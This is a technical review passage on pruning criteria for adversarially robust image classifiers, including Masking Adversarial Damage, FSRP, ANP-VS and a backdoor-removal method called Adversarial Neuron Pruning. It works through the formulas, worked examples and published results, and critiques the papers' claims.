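$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L^\top \Delta w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top H\, \Delta w ,$$

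where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how sharply the loss curves. In a fully trained network the gradient is close to zero, so only the curvature term remains. If one ignores interactions between weights, deleting weight $w_k$ costs about $\tfrac{1}{2} w_k^2 H_{kk}$. A weight of 0.5 with curvature 4 costs 0.5, while a weight of 2 with curvature 0.1 costs only 0.2. Magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight first and this criterion the larger one.

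The argument breaks down on adversarial examples, because even an adversarially trained network gets many of them wrong and the gradient there isn't zero. Filter Robustness Estimation makes use of that gradient. Lee and colleagues remove it instead. For each adversarial image, they spend 20 optimisation steps finding a soft mask $m^*$, with entries anywhere between 0 and 1, that scales the weights so that the network handles the image well. They treat the masked network as the fully trained one and compute

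$$\Delta L_{\text{MAD}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[w \odot (1-m^*)]^\top H\,[w \odot (1-m^*)] .$$

Each weight's share of this quantity is its "adversarial saliency". They average the saliency over the images, delete the weights with the lowest average, and adversarially train the rest for 60 epochs.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so for a VGG-16 with 14.7 million weights it has about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries. Lee and colleagues approximate it from gradients and layer inputs, keeping the interactions between weights that feed the same output channel and dropping those between channels. In a layer with 512 output channels, this cuts the computation by a factor of 512², or about 262,000.

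The formula gives a score of zero to any weight that the mask leaves at full strength, however useful that weight is to the network. A weight scores high when the mask shrinks it and the loss curves steeply in that direction, which means that shrinking it helped on adversarial images. Someone following the reasoning behind vulnerability might delete such a weight, but Lee and colleagues keep it. They argue that small changes to these weights easily flip predictions on adversarial examples, so the weights matter to what adversarial training can learn. The formula alone doesn't settle which choice is right, so the case for the criterion depends on experiments.

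They retrained every baseline in the same set-up and removed 90% of the weights. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

| Dataset | Network | Unpruned | Magnitude | HYDRA | Masking Adversarial Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
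| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | 52.7 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 55.1 |

The new criterion scores highest in every row, 0.4 to 2.6 points above the better of magnitude pruning and HYDRA, though leads of under a point could easily be noise. The order was the same on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, no pruned network matches its unpruned original. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks pruned with the new criterion beat the original by more than two points, but magnitude pruning and HYDRA also beat it in some rows. The extra round of adversarial training, or the sparsity itself, may explain much of that gain.

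An ablation with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 tests the score more directly. With 90% of the weights removed, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.1% after deleting the lowest-scoring weights, 39.7% after deleting at random, and 38.7% after deleting the highest-scoring weights. With 99% removed, the figures were 35.0%, 28.4% and 30.1%. The score clearly finds weights that are safe to delete, but it is much worse at finding indispensable ones, since deleting the highest-scoring weights did about as much harm as deleting at random, and slightly less at 99%. Retraining can apparently rebuild much of what those weights did.

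The highest scores cluster in the first layers. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that those layers are fragile and need more protection. *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also uses layer-by-layer sensitivity to guide pruning.

### Keeping filters with smooth outputs

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency-features for edge intelligence*, score filters by the frequency content of their feature maps rather than by distortion or loss. A Fourier transform splits a feature map into slowly varying patterns (low frequencies) and rapidly varying ones (high frequencies). They observed that a robust network relies more on the low-frequency part of the feature maps of adversarial examples and ignores the high-frequency part. Their method, FSRP, therefore scores each filter by the ratio of low-frequency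 to high-frequency components in its feature map and removes the lowest-scoring filters layer by layer.

For example, the strip 3, 1, 3, 1 is a constant 2 plus an alternation of ±1, so its ratio is 2. The strip 4, 0, 4, 0 is a constant 2 plus an alternation of ±2, so its ratio is 1, and its filter would be pruned first. Multiplying a filter's output by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so the score avoids the scaling problem that vulnerability has.

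Qian and colleagues report a 14.1% improvement in robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 90% pruning. Lee and colleagues beat the next-best method by only 1.6 points on the same network at the same sparsity, but they removed single weights. Removing filters can make rival methods collapse, as it did on the VGG-16 of Cao and colleagues, so a large lead is weak evidence that the score itself is good.

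Evidence on the premise is mixed. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) found that an ordinary ResNet performs worse as noise contains more high frequencies, and that making an adversarially trained model focus on low frequencies further improved its robustness to high-frequency noise. But neither adversarial training nor the added focus did much to improve robustness to very low-frequency noise. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples harm ordinary models, while the low and middle frequencies harm robust ones.

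In a robust network, a filter with a high ratio may therefore carry both the most useful signal and the perturbations that still get through. It resembles unit P in the example, which is worth keeping despite its distortion. The ratio doesn't distinguish such a filter from one whose smooth output is useless, because it doesn't take the classes into account.

### A backdoor defence with the same initials

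The initials ANP also stand for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, a 2021 method that has little to do with adversarial examples. Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, want to repair a network that someone else has trained and that may contain a backdoor. They leave the images alone and perturb the network. Each neuron's weights and bias may change by a relative amount of at most $\epsilon$, and the attack looks for the changes that raise the loss most on clean images:

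$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\in\, [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big).$$

Here $\delta$ and $\xi$ contain one relative change per neuron for its weights $w$ and bias $b$, respectively, and $n$ is the number of neurons. Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, two of them with backdoors. The backdoored networks made more errors at every perturbation size, and most of their errors were predictions of the backdoor's target class, even though no image contained a trigger. Wu and Wang explain that a backdoor neuron is almost inactive on clean images, and that enlarging its weights and bias can activate it.

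They then learn a mask with one entry per neuron, which balances the loss on clean images against the loss under the worst perturbation:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\in\, [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$, the method prunes neurons whose final mask value is below 0.2. In networks with batch normalisation, it perturbs the learned scale and shift instead. A ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, compared with 11 million weights, so 500 clean images were enough to decide which neurons to prune, and the method needs no fine-tuning.

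Across six backdoor attacks, removing sensitive neurons reduced the average share of triggered images assigned to the attacker's class from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 points. The loss in clean accuracy is small because the backdoor neurons contribute almost nothing to classifying ordinary images. In an adversarially trained classifier, the units that move most may also be important for classification, as P is, so the success against backdoors is not evidence for pruning such a classifier by vulnerability.

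## Learning a Bayesian pruning mask on adversarial examples

ANP-VS (adversarial neural pruning with vulnerability suppression), which Madaan and colleagues published in 2020, learns which units to remove during adversarial training, using a mask based on beta-Bernoulli dropout. Lee, Kim and colleagues developed that technique in *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout* (2018) to shrink networks, without considering adversarial attacks. (They are not the Lee and Kim who wrote *Masking Adversarial Damage*.) ANP-VS trains the same kind of mask on adversarial examples and adds a penalty on vulnerability when it updates the weights.

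### A keep probability for each unit

Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training, all with the same fixed probability, so that the network doesn't rely on any single one. Beta-Bernoulli dropout instead learns a separate keep probability $\pi_k$ for each unit $k$. For every training image, it samples a mask entry $z_k$ for each unit, which is 1 with probability $\pi_k$ and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the unit's output by $z_k$. In a convolutional layer, each channel has a single mask entry.

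Gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, but it can move a probability from 0.60 to 0.61.

The method is Bayesian because it learns a distribution over each keep probability. It starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and training replaces this with a posterior, which takes the data into account. Each weight still has a single learned value, as in ordinary training. A fully Bayesian network typically stores a mean and a spread for every weight, and Madaan and colleagues list theirs at 200% of the ordinary network's memory. The mask adds only two numbers per unit. For a layer with 512 filters of size 3×3 and 512 input channels, that is 1,024 numbers in addition to 2.4 million weights.

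### A prior that favours small networks

Lee and colleagues (2018) draw each keep probability from a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$\pi_k \sim \text{beta}(c, 1), \qquad z_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_k), \qquad c = \alpha/K .$$

$K$ is the number of units in the layer, and $\alpha$ controls how many of them are expected to stay under the prior. In practice, the ratio $c = \alpha/K$ is fixed at $10^{-4}$ for every layer. The mean of beta$(c,1)$ is $c/(c+1)$, so the prior probability of keeping each unit is about 1 in 10,000, and a unit stays only if the data outweigh this prior. In a layer of 512 filters, the expected number of active filters before training is 0.05.

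The exact posterior is out of reach for a deep network. The usual workaround is variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions $q$ and searches within it for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family is the Kumaraswamy distribution, which has two learnable parameters per unit, $a$ and $b$:

$$q(\pi; a, b) = a\,b\,\pi^{a-1}(1-\pi^a)^{b-1}.$$

It closely resembles the beta distribution, and with $b = 1$ the two are identical. Its advantage is that a single line of arithmetic produces a sample. Given a random number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,

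$$\pi = \left(1 - u^{1/b}\right)^{1/a}.$$

All the randomness sits in $u$, so the formula has ordinary derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$, and gradient descent can train them.

### Computing one mask value

A coin flip blocks the gradient. If a unit's keep probability rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the coin almost always lands the same way, so the loss doesn't change and training gets no signal. Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore replace the coin with a smooth version that can take any value between 0 and 1:

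$$z = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

Here $u$ is a second uniform random number, and $\tau$, set to 0.1, is a temperature that controls how close the result is to 0 or 1.

If a unit has $a = 2$ and $b = 2$ and the first random number is 0.41, the square root of that number is 0.64. Subtracting this from 1 leaves 0.36, whose square root gives a keep probability of $\pi = 0.60$. If the second random number is 0.45, the two logarithms are 0.405 and −0.201, and their unrounded values add up to 0.205. Dividing by 0.1 gives 2.05, and the sigmoid of 2.05 is 0.886, which multiplies the unit's output on this image.

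With a second random number of 0.30, the same unit would get a mask value of 0.012 and be almost off. The mask value exceeds one half whenever the second number is above 0.4, which happens 60% of the time, so rounding it reproduces the original coin exactly. Unlike the coin, the smooth value changes with small changes in $\pi$. If $\pi$ rises from 0.60 to 0.61 and the second number is still 0.45, the mask value rises from 0.886 to 0.922.

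The temperature is a compromise. At $\tau = 0.1$, about 10% of this unit's mask values fall between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest are nearly on or off. At $\tau = 1$, 79% would fall in that range, and the network would train with many partly active units that the pruned network won't have. A much lower temperature would make the mask close to a coin flip again, which has no usable gradient.

### The cost of keeping a unit

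Training the mask means balancing two things, how well the masked network classifies and how far the keep probabilities stray from the prior. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With the Kumaraswamy distribution and this prior, each unit's KL divergence has an exact formula:

$$D_k = \frac{a-c}{a}\left(-\gamma - \Psi(b) - \frac{1}{b}\right) + \log\frac{ab}{c} - \frac{b-1}{b},$$

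where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, a standard special function. For $b = 1$ it reduces to $\log(a/c) - 1 + c/a$, which is simple enough to tabulate with $c = 10^{-4}$:

| $a$ (with $b=1$) | Average keep probability | KL cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 1.4 |
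| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The penalty for keeping a unit half the time is nearly 80% of the penalty for keeping it 91% of the time, so training tends to push a unit either towards full use or down to the prior.

ANP-VS balances this cost against the probability that the masked network gives to the correct labels $y_n$ of the adversarial images $\tilde x_n$. The objective is

$$\max_{a,\,b}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid \tilde x_n;\, \theta \odot z)\big] - \beta \sum_k D_k .$$

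The logarithm is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, $\mathbb{E}_q$ averages over random masks, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the beta distribution, sets how strongly the objective favors sparsity. The commands published by Madaan and colleagues use $\beta = 4$ for MNIST, 2 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100.

At $\beta = 2$, the formula gives a total penalty of 21 for holding a unit at a keep probability of 0.91. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the unit is worth keeping if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.0004 per image. That is a tiny amount, but the penalties for 512 such units add up to 0.22 per image. A unit that duplicates another's work may not lower the loss by even 0.0004.

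Madaan and colleagues print this objective with a sign error. Their final formula for the mask minimises the log-likelihood minus $\beta$ times the KL term. At $\beta = 1$, a mask with a log-likelihood of −30 and a KL term of 5 scores −35, while one with a log-likelihood of −90 and a KL term of 10 scores −100, so the formula selects the second mask, which is worse on both counts. Lee and colleagues (2018) correctly maximise the corresponding expression, which is equivalent to minimising the negative log-likelihood plus $\beta$ times the KL term. The mistake must be only in the notation, since a network trained on the printed version would have learned to misclassify its training images.

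The quantity being maximised is called the evidence lower bound because, on clean data with $\beta = 1$, it can't exceed the log-probability that the model assigns to the training labels. Lee and colleagues point out that it remains a lower bound when $\beta$ is above 1. It also remains one on adversarial examples, provided that the attack makes the correct label less likely, because that only lowers its value. But maximising a looser bound no longer finds the closest approximation to the posterior. The Bayesian theory in ANP-VS is therefore better seen as a source of a workable sparsity penalty than as a guarantee about the resulting keep probabilities.

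On clean images, the multiplier controls network size. Lee and colleagues (2018) tried values from 1 to 8 on a small fully connected MNIST network. From the lightest to the heaviest compression they obtained, memory use fell from 7.5% to 3.0% of the original, while the error rate rose from 1.26% to 1.59%, still below the uncompressed network's 1.63%.

### When a unit is removed

After training, each unit has an average keep probability, given by

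$$\mathbb{E}_q[\pi_k] = \frac{b\,\Gamma(1+1/a)\,\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(1+1/a+b)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The unit with $a = b = 2$ has an average of 0.53 and would stay. Lee and colleagues (2018) remove a unit when its average falls below $10^{-3}$. They call this average the "expected dropout mask probability", which is ambiguous, but their formulas leave no doubt that it is the probability that the mask equals 1.

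Madaan and colleagues describe the threshold as applying to the "expected drop probability", but it should apply to the expected keep probability, as in the 2018 rule, which removes a unit when that probability is below the threshold. A unit with a keep probability of 0.0005 has a drop probability of 0.9995, so removing units whose drop probability falls below a small threshold would delete the units the mask is most certain to keep and spare the useless ones.

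Lee and colleagues also tried thresholds of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ and found no significant difference. The cost table suggests that this is because only the loss keeps a unit above the prior, so a useless unit drifts towards 0.0001, while a useful one gains little from an intermediate value.

At test time, the 2018 method stops sampling the mask at random and multiplies each surviving unit by its average keep probability. Besides speeding up the network, this makes its robustness easier to test. With a random mask, an attacker would compute gradients on one draw and the network would answer using another, so a simple attack could look weaker than it is.

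### The training loop

ANP-VS starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. The commands published by Madaan and colleagues first train a base model and then run up to 200 epochs of the method itself. For each batch of images, the procedure is:

1. Build an adversarial version of every image with PGD. The attack computes its gradients through the masked network, so it targets the network that will remain after pruning and not the dense one.
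2. Update the mask parameters $a$ and $b$ of every unit to lower the loss on those adversarial images plus $\beta$ times the KL term.
3. Update the weights to lower the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the network's vulnerability.

The attack in the first step uses ten iterations of size 0.007 within a bound of 0.03 on the CIFAR datasets, and 20 iterations of size 0.01 within a bound of 0.3 on MNIST. The 20 MNIST iterations cover at most 0.2, so the training attack can't reach the edge of the allowed region unless it starts from a random point, whereas the 40-iteration attack used for testing can.

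The objective in the third step is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{class}}(\theta \odot M) + \lambda V ,$$

where $M$ is the mask, $L_{\text{class}}$ the classification loss and $V$ the network's vulnerability. Madaan and colleagues call the second term the vulnerability suppression loss. Its gradient pulls each unit's clean and adversarial outputs towards each other. Because the slope of an absolute value is constant, the pull on a pair of outputs is as strong for a small gap as for a large one.

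The published values of $\lambda$ are 0.0001 for CIFAR-10, 0.001 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 value looks too small to matter. Madaan and colleagues report a vulnerability of 0.050 for an adversarially trained network on that dataset. If the training loss averages vulnerability in the same way, the penalty is $0.0001 \times 0.050 = 0.000005$, while the classification loss would be somewhere near 1 for a network that still misclassifies about half of its adversarial images. On CIFAR-100, the same arithmetic gives $0.1 \times 0.079 = 0.008$, which is still small but could plausibly have some effect. The formula averages the changes over units and positions, but the code may sum them, which would make the penalty hundreds or thousands of times larger.

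### Vulnerability has no direct say in what is removed

In the algorithm as written, $V$ appears only in the loss for the weights. The mask parameters are trained on the classification loss on adversarial images and the sparsity prior. The algorithm doesn't rank units by vulnerability to decide which to remove. A highly vulnerable unit stays if the network classifies adversarial images better with it.

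This differs from how Madaan and colleagues describe the method. Their abstract proposes a Bayesian framework to "prune features with high vulnerability". An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Neural Pruning* (2019), is closer to the mathematics in describing the framework as prioritising features "based on their contribution to both the original and adversarial loss". Its abstract also describes the result as pruning vulnerable features, but it does not mention the vulnerability suppression loss, which was added to the title only in 2020.

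The two rules can make opposite choices. In the earlier example with units P, Q and R, a vulnerability ranking removes P, the unit that the layer needs most. The ANP-VS mask keeps P, because removing it would raise the adversarial loss, and drops Q instead. A vulnerability ranking removes a dead unit last, but the mask drops it among the first, because switching it off doesn't raise the adversarial loss and avoids the KL penalty.

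In both cases the mask's selection is the better one, so the mismatch favors the method and is a problem only for the explanation. ANP-VS belongs with the criteria that keep what the adversarial loss depends on, such as Filter Robustness Estimation, but it learns its scores by gradient descent instead of computing them directly from the weights and gradients. It also avoids the problem that rescaling causes for the vulnerability measure, because rescaling a ReLU unit does not change the network's output under any mask.

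Vulnerability can still affect pruning indirectly. The penalty changes the weights, and therefore which units help on adversarial images. If it shrinks a unit's output until the unit contributes little, the sparsity prior may remove that unit. Units that amplify perturbations without carrying much signal also tend to raise the adversarial loss, so many of the units that the mask removes may well have high vulnerability. This would be a side effect of selecting units by how much they help on adversarial images.

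Adding $V$ to the mask's loss would make the description accurate, but would probably change little at the published settings. Because $V$ averages over the units in a layer and then over 14 layers, a highly vulnerable unit with a score of 0.3 in a 512-filter layer of VGG-16 contributes only about 0.00004 to it. At the CIFAR-100 value of $\lambda$, removing the unit would reduce $\lambda V$ by 0.000004 per image. It would reduce the KL term at $\beta = 1$ by about 0.0002, some fifty times as much.

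The amount of pruning supports the same conclusion. Madaan and colleagues also ran Bayesian pruning with ordinary training, without adversarial examples or a vulnerability penalty. The table gives the percentage of the network removed.

| Dataset | Bayesian pruning, ordinary training | ANP-VS | $\beta$ in ANP-VS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.48 | 84.16 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.92 | 76.53 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.48 | 66.80 | 1 |

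Training on adversarial examples changed the sparsity by 0.6 to 3.3 points. The prior and its weight seem to determine roughly how much is pruned, and the data determine which units. The sparsity also falls as $\beta$ falls, but the datasets get harder in the same order, which could explain the trend. These totals don't show whether the two methods remove the same units. Comparing the two masks unit by unit, and checking how vulnerable the removed units were before pruning, would show how strongly the adversarial loss favors removing vulnerable units.

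### The information bottleneck variant

The mask doesn't have to come from beta-Bernoulli dropout. In an appendix, Madaan and colleagues give a second version of their method built on the variational information bottleneck, which Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, had used to prune ordinary networks. The information bottleneck is the idea that each layer should pass on as little as possible about the layer before it, while keeping what is needed to predict the label. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another, makes this precise. For a layer with output $h_i$, the aim is to minimise

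$$\gamma_i\, I(h_i; h_{i-1}) - I(h_i; y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\gamma_i$ sets how strongly to compress layer $i$.

Nobody can compute these terms exactly for a realistic network, so Dai and colleagues replace them with an approximation that has a simple form. They multiply each unit's output by a noisy gate, $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are learnable and $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise from a standard normal distribution. The compression term then becomes a penalty per unit of

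$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The ratio $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ measures the gate's signal relative to its noise. A unit with $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ has a ratio of 81 and a penalty of 4.4. A unit with $\mu = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has a ratio of 0.01 and almost no penalty, but noise swamps its output to the next layer.

The logarithm makes the penalty favour a few strong units over many weak ones. Two units with a ratio of 10 each have a total penalty of 4.8, while one unit with a ratio of 20 and another with a ratio of zero have a total of 3.0. Raising the noise on a useful unit harms classification, so training makes noise dominant only in units where this barely increases the loss.

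In deriving this penalty, Dai and colleagues drop one term because the method compresses well without it. The final loss is therefore not a strict bound on the original objective, and they justify it separately. They prove that, under some conditions, a unit whose ratio is zero at a minimum of the loss carries no information about the previous layer, so removing it is safe. They also prove that if the next layer completely ignores a unit, its ratio must be zero at any minimum.

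After training, the method deletes every unit whose ratio $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ is close to zero, using a fixed cut-off. Stochastic training never brings a ratio to exactly zero, but Dai and colleagues found a clear gap between useless and useful units, so the exact cut-off made little difference. The remaining gates then lose their noise and multiply by $\mu$ alone. In the adversarial version, the gates learn from the loss on adversarial examples, but the removal rule still does not use vulnerability.

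Earlier researchers used the variational information bottleneck to make networks more resistant to attack, but Dai and colleagues state that their own purpose was unrelated. Jian and colleagues later based their method on a different measure of dependence between layers, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.

On clean images, neither the beta-Bernoulli mask nor the information bottleneck mask is clearly better. Lee and colleagues (2018) compared them on a VGG-style network for CIFAR-10. The beta-Bernoulli mask reduced memory to 7.9% of the original with 7.18% error, and the information bottleneck reduced it to 10.3% with 7.01% error. The difference in error is about the size of the variation between runs.

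## Whether suppressing feature vulnerability adds robustness

Madaan and colleagues reported in 2020 that ANP-VS had 3.28 to 6.36 points higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training on three datasets, after removing at least about two thirds of the network. They concluded that "the improvements come from the suppression of feature-level vulnerability". Their figures are stronger evidence for the gain than for that explanation.

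### Results on three datasets

They trained a LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The main test was a 40-step PGD attack with full knowledge of the network and perturbations of at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
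| Adversarial training | 99.14 / 88.03 | 87.50 / 49.85 | 57.79 / 19.07 |
| Adversarial training from pretrained weights | 99.18 / 88.26 | 87.50 / 52.25 | 57.14 / 19.86 |
| Bayesian network, adversarially trained | 99.16 / 88.44 | 86.69 / 51.87 | 53.75 / 19.40 |
| TRADES | 99.07 / 89.67 | 80.33 / 52.08 | 56.70 / 21.21 |
| ADMM | 99.01 / 88.47 | 78.15 / 47.37 | 52.52 / 19.65 |
| ANP-VS | 99.05 / 91.31 | 88.18 / 56.21 | 59.15 / 22.35 |

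The Bayesian network learns a distribution for every weight. TRADES penalizes any difference between the network's predictions on a clean image and on its adversarial version, so it does at the output roughly what the vulnerability penalty does in the hidden layers. ADMM is the pruning method of Ye and colleagues, run at 75% sparsity on the CIFAR datasets and 80% on MNIST.

ANP-VS has the highest robust accuracy in every column. It beats the next-best method by 3.96 points on CIFAR-10, where that method is pretrained adversarial training, and by 1.64 points on MNIST and 1.14 on CIFAR-100, where it is TRADES. ANP-VS also has the best clean accuracy of the six methods on both CIFAR datasets, which is unusual because methods that raise robustness tend to lower clean accuracy, as TRADES does here.

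Madaan and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, using adversarial examples made against a separate adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, ANP-VS classified 71.44% of these correctly, compared with 63.70% for plain adversarial training and 66.10% for the pretrained version. On CIFAR-100 the figures, in the same order, were 37.01%, 32.47% and 35.42%. On MNIST nearly every adversarially trained network scored between 94% and 95.5%.

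### The mask contributes most of the gain

An ablation on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10 separates the effect of the learned mask from that of the vulnerability suppression loss:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.85% | 0.050 |
| With the suppression loss | 51.52% | 0.024 |
| With the mask | 55.63% | 0.022 |
| With both (ANP-VS) | 56.21% | 0.019 |

The suppression loss adds 1.67 points to a dense network and 0.58 points, or 58 of the 10,000 test images, to a masked one. The mask adds 5.78 points without the loss and 4.69 with it. The mask alone therefore provides about nine tenths of the total gain, although its training does not use vulnerability and the suppression loss acts on it directly.

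The suppression loss more than halved vulnerability, which is surprising given its small published weight. Either the code sums the changes over units instead of averaging them, or the two networks differed in some other way, such as their starting weights.

### Testing the distortion argument

Madaan and colleagues conjecture that attacks cause misclassification mainly by turning a small change to the image into a large distortion of the hidden features. Pruning a unit removes its distortion, and the suppression loss reduces the distortion of the remaining units. If they are right, a network that has gone through both should be more robust.

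The opening premise holds in the extreme case where no feature in the last hidden layer moves, because the class scores then can't move either and the attack fails. But no trained network gets near zero distortion, and at ordinary levels the outcome also depends on which way the features move and how far ahead the correct class was. The argument therefore requires a stronger claim, that a network with lower average vulnerability will be more robust.

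Ordinary Bayesian pruning already counts against that claim, because it produced a less vulnerable but far less robust network than adversarial training did. That comparison is a little unfair to the argument, since only one of the two networks saw adversarial examples in training. Here are the networks that all had adversarial training, ordered by their vulnerability on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Vulnerability, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Vulnerability, CIFAR-100 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
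|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.267 | 51.87% | 0.446 | 19.40% |
| Adversarial training | 0.050 | 49.85% | 0.079 | 19.07% |
| TRADES | 0.045 | 52.08% | 0.065 | 21.21% |
| Pretrained | 0.041 | 52.25% | 0.071 | 19.86% |
| ADMM | 0.034 | 47.37% | 0.060 | 19.65% |
| ANP-VS | 0.019 | 56.21% | 0.035 | 22.35% |

Four of the six methods (adversarial training, TRADES, pretraining and ANP-VS) fit the argument, with lower vulnerability accompanying higher robust accuracy on both datasets. The Bayesian network does not fit, since it has more than five times the vulnerability of plain adversarial training and slightly better robustness. Neither does ADMM, which has the second-lowest vulnerability on both datasets but the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. ADMM is the more important exception because it is the only pruned network in the table besides ANP-VS, and the argument is that pruning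 helps by lowering distortion.

Across these six networks and the two without adversarial training, the published CIFAR-10 figures give a rank correlation of −0.31 between vulnerability and robustness. A value of −1 would mean that the less vulnerable of any two networks is always the more robust. Without ANP-VS, the correlation is 0.04, which is essentially zero. It is stronger on CIFAR-100, at −0.67 with ANP-VS and −0.50 without it. Eight networks are too few for any of these values to mean much, but if low vulnerability were a leading cause of robustness, the correlation ought to be clearer.

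On MNIST, the Bayesian network has eight times the vulnerability of plain adversarial training and the pretrained network nine times, yet all three have almost the same robust accuracy. Differences in feature scale could explain these counterexamples to the argument that suppressing vulnerability adds robustness. But if scale can distort comparisons between networks by a factor of nine, the low vulnerability of ANP-VS is not good evidence for the argument either.

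The ablation offers a closer comparison, because two of its networks ended up with nearly the same vulnerability, 0.024 with the suppression loss and 0.022 with the mask. The masked network is still 4.11 points more robust. The suppression loss added 1.67 points of robustness while lowering vulnerability by 0.026. At that rate, the remaining difference of 0.002 would account for only about 0.1 points, so the mask must be improving robustness in some other way as well.

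Madaan and colleagues also varied the weight of the sparsity term to get networks of different sizes. ANP-VS stayed ahead of adversarial training on both CIFAR datasets up to about 80% sparsity, after which its clean and robust accuracy fell. This drop is a problem for the simple form of the argument, since every removed unit counts as zero vulnerability and average vulnerability should keep falling. The drop fits the mask's training objective well enough, because past some point the prior removes units that the network needs.

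Low vulnerability often seems to accompany robustness without being its main source. Adversarial training favors stable predictions, which are easier to produce from stable features. The suppression loss may still add perhaps a point or so of robust accuracy. One could test this by keeping the mask fixed, varying only $\lambda$, and checking whether robust accuracy rises as vulnerability falls.

### Pretraining and noise

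ANP-VS starts from a network pretrained with ordinary training. The adversarial training baseline apparently does not, so a pretrained baseline is the fairer comparison. Pretraining alone raised robust accuracy by 2.40 points on CIFAR-10, 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and 0.23 on MNIST. That accounts for 38% of the reported gain on CIFAR-10, a quarter on CIFAR-100 and almost none on MNIST.

The same correction could change the ablation. If the network with only the suppression loss also started from pretrained weights, the loss would have added no robustness, since the network reached 51.52% and those weights give 52.25% without the loss. The mask would keep a gain of 3.38 points. Madaan and colleagues compared the ablation only with plain adversarial training, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether the loss improves on the pretrained weights.

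Noise might also explain the gain in robustness. The mask is random during training, so the network must work with a different set of active units on each image, much as with dropout. The adversarially trained Bayesian network, which has random weights and no pruning, beat plain adversarial training by 2.02 points on CIFAR-10, though by less than half a point on the other two datasets. Training with random masks that never lead to pruning would test this directly, but the published comparisons don't include it.

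### Sparsity as a regulariser

Pruning might improve robustness simply by acting as a regulariser, whatever happens to the features, because a smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training images. Adversarial training is prone to an acute form of overfitting, called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising.

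Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, tested this with pruning methods that ignore vulnerability. Their Flying Bird method starts from a random sparse network and trains it adversarially. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes the active weights closest to zero and restores the same number of inactive weights with the largest gradients. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity during training. It removes more weights if the gap between training and test robustness has widened in most of the last five epochs, and restores more if the loss on held-out images has stalled.

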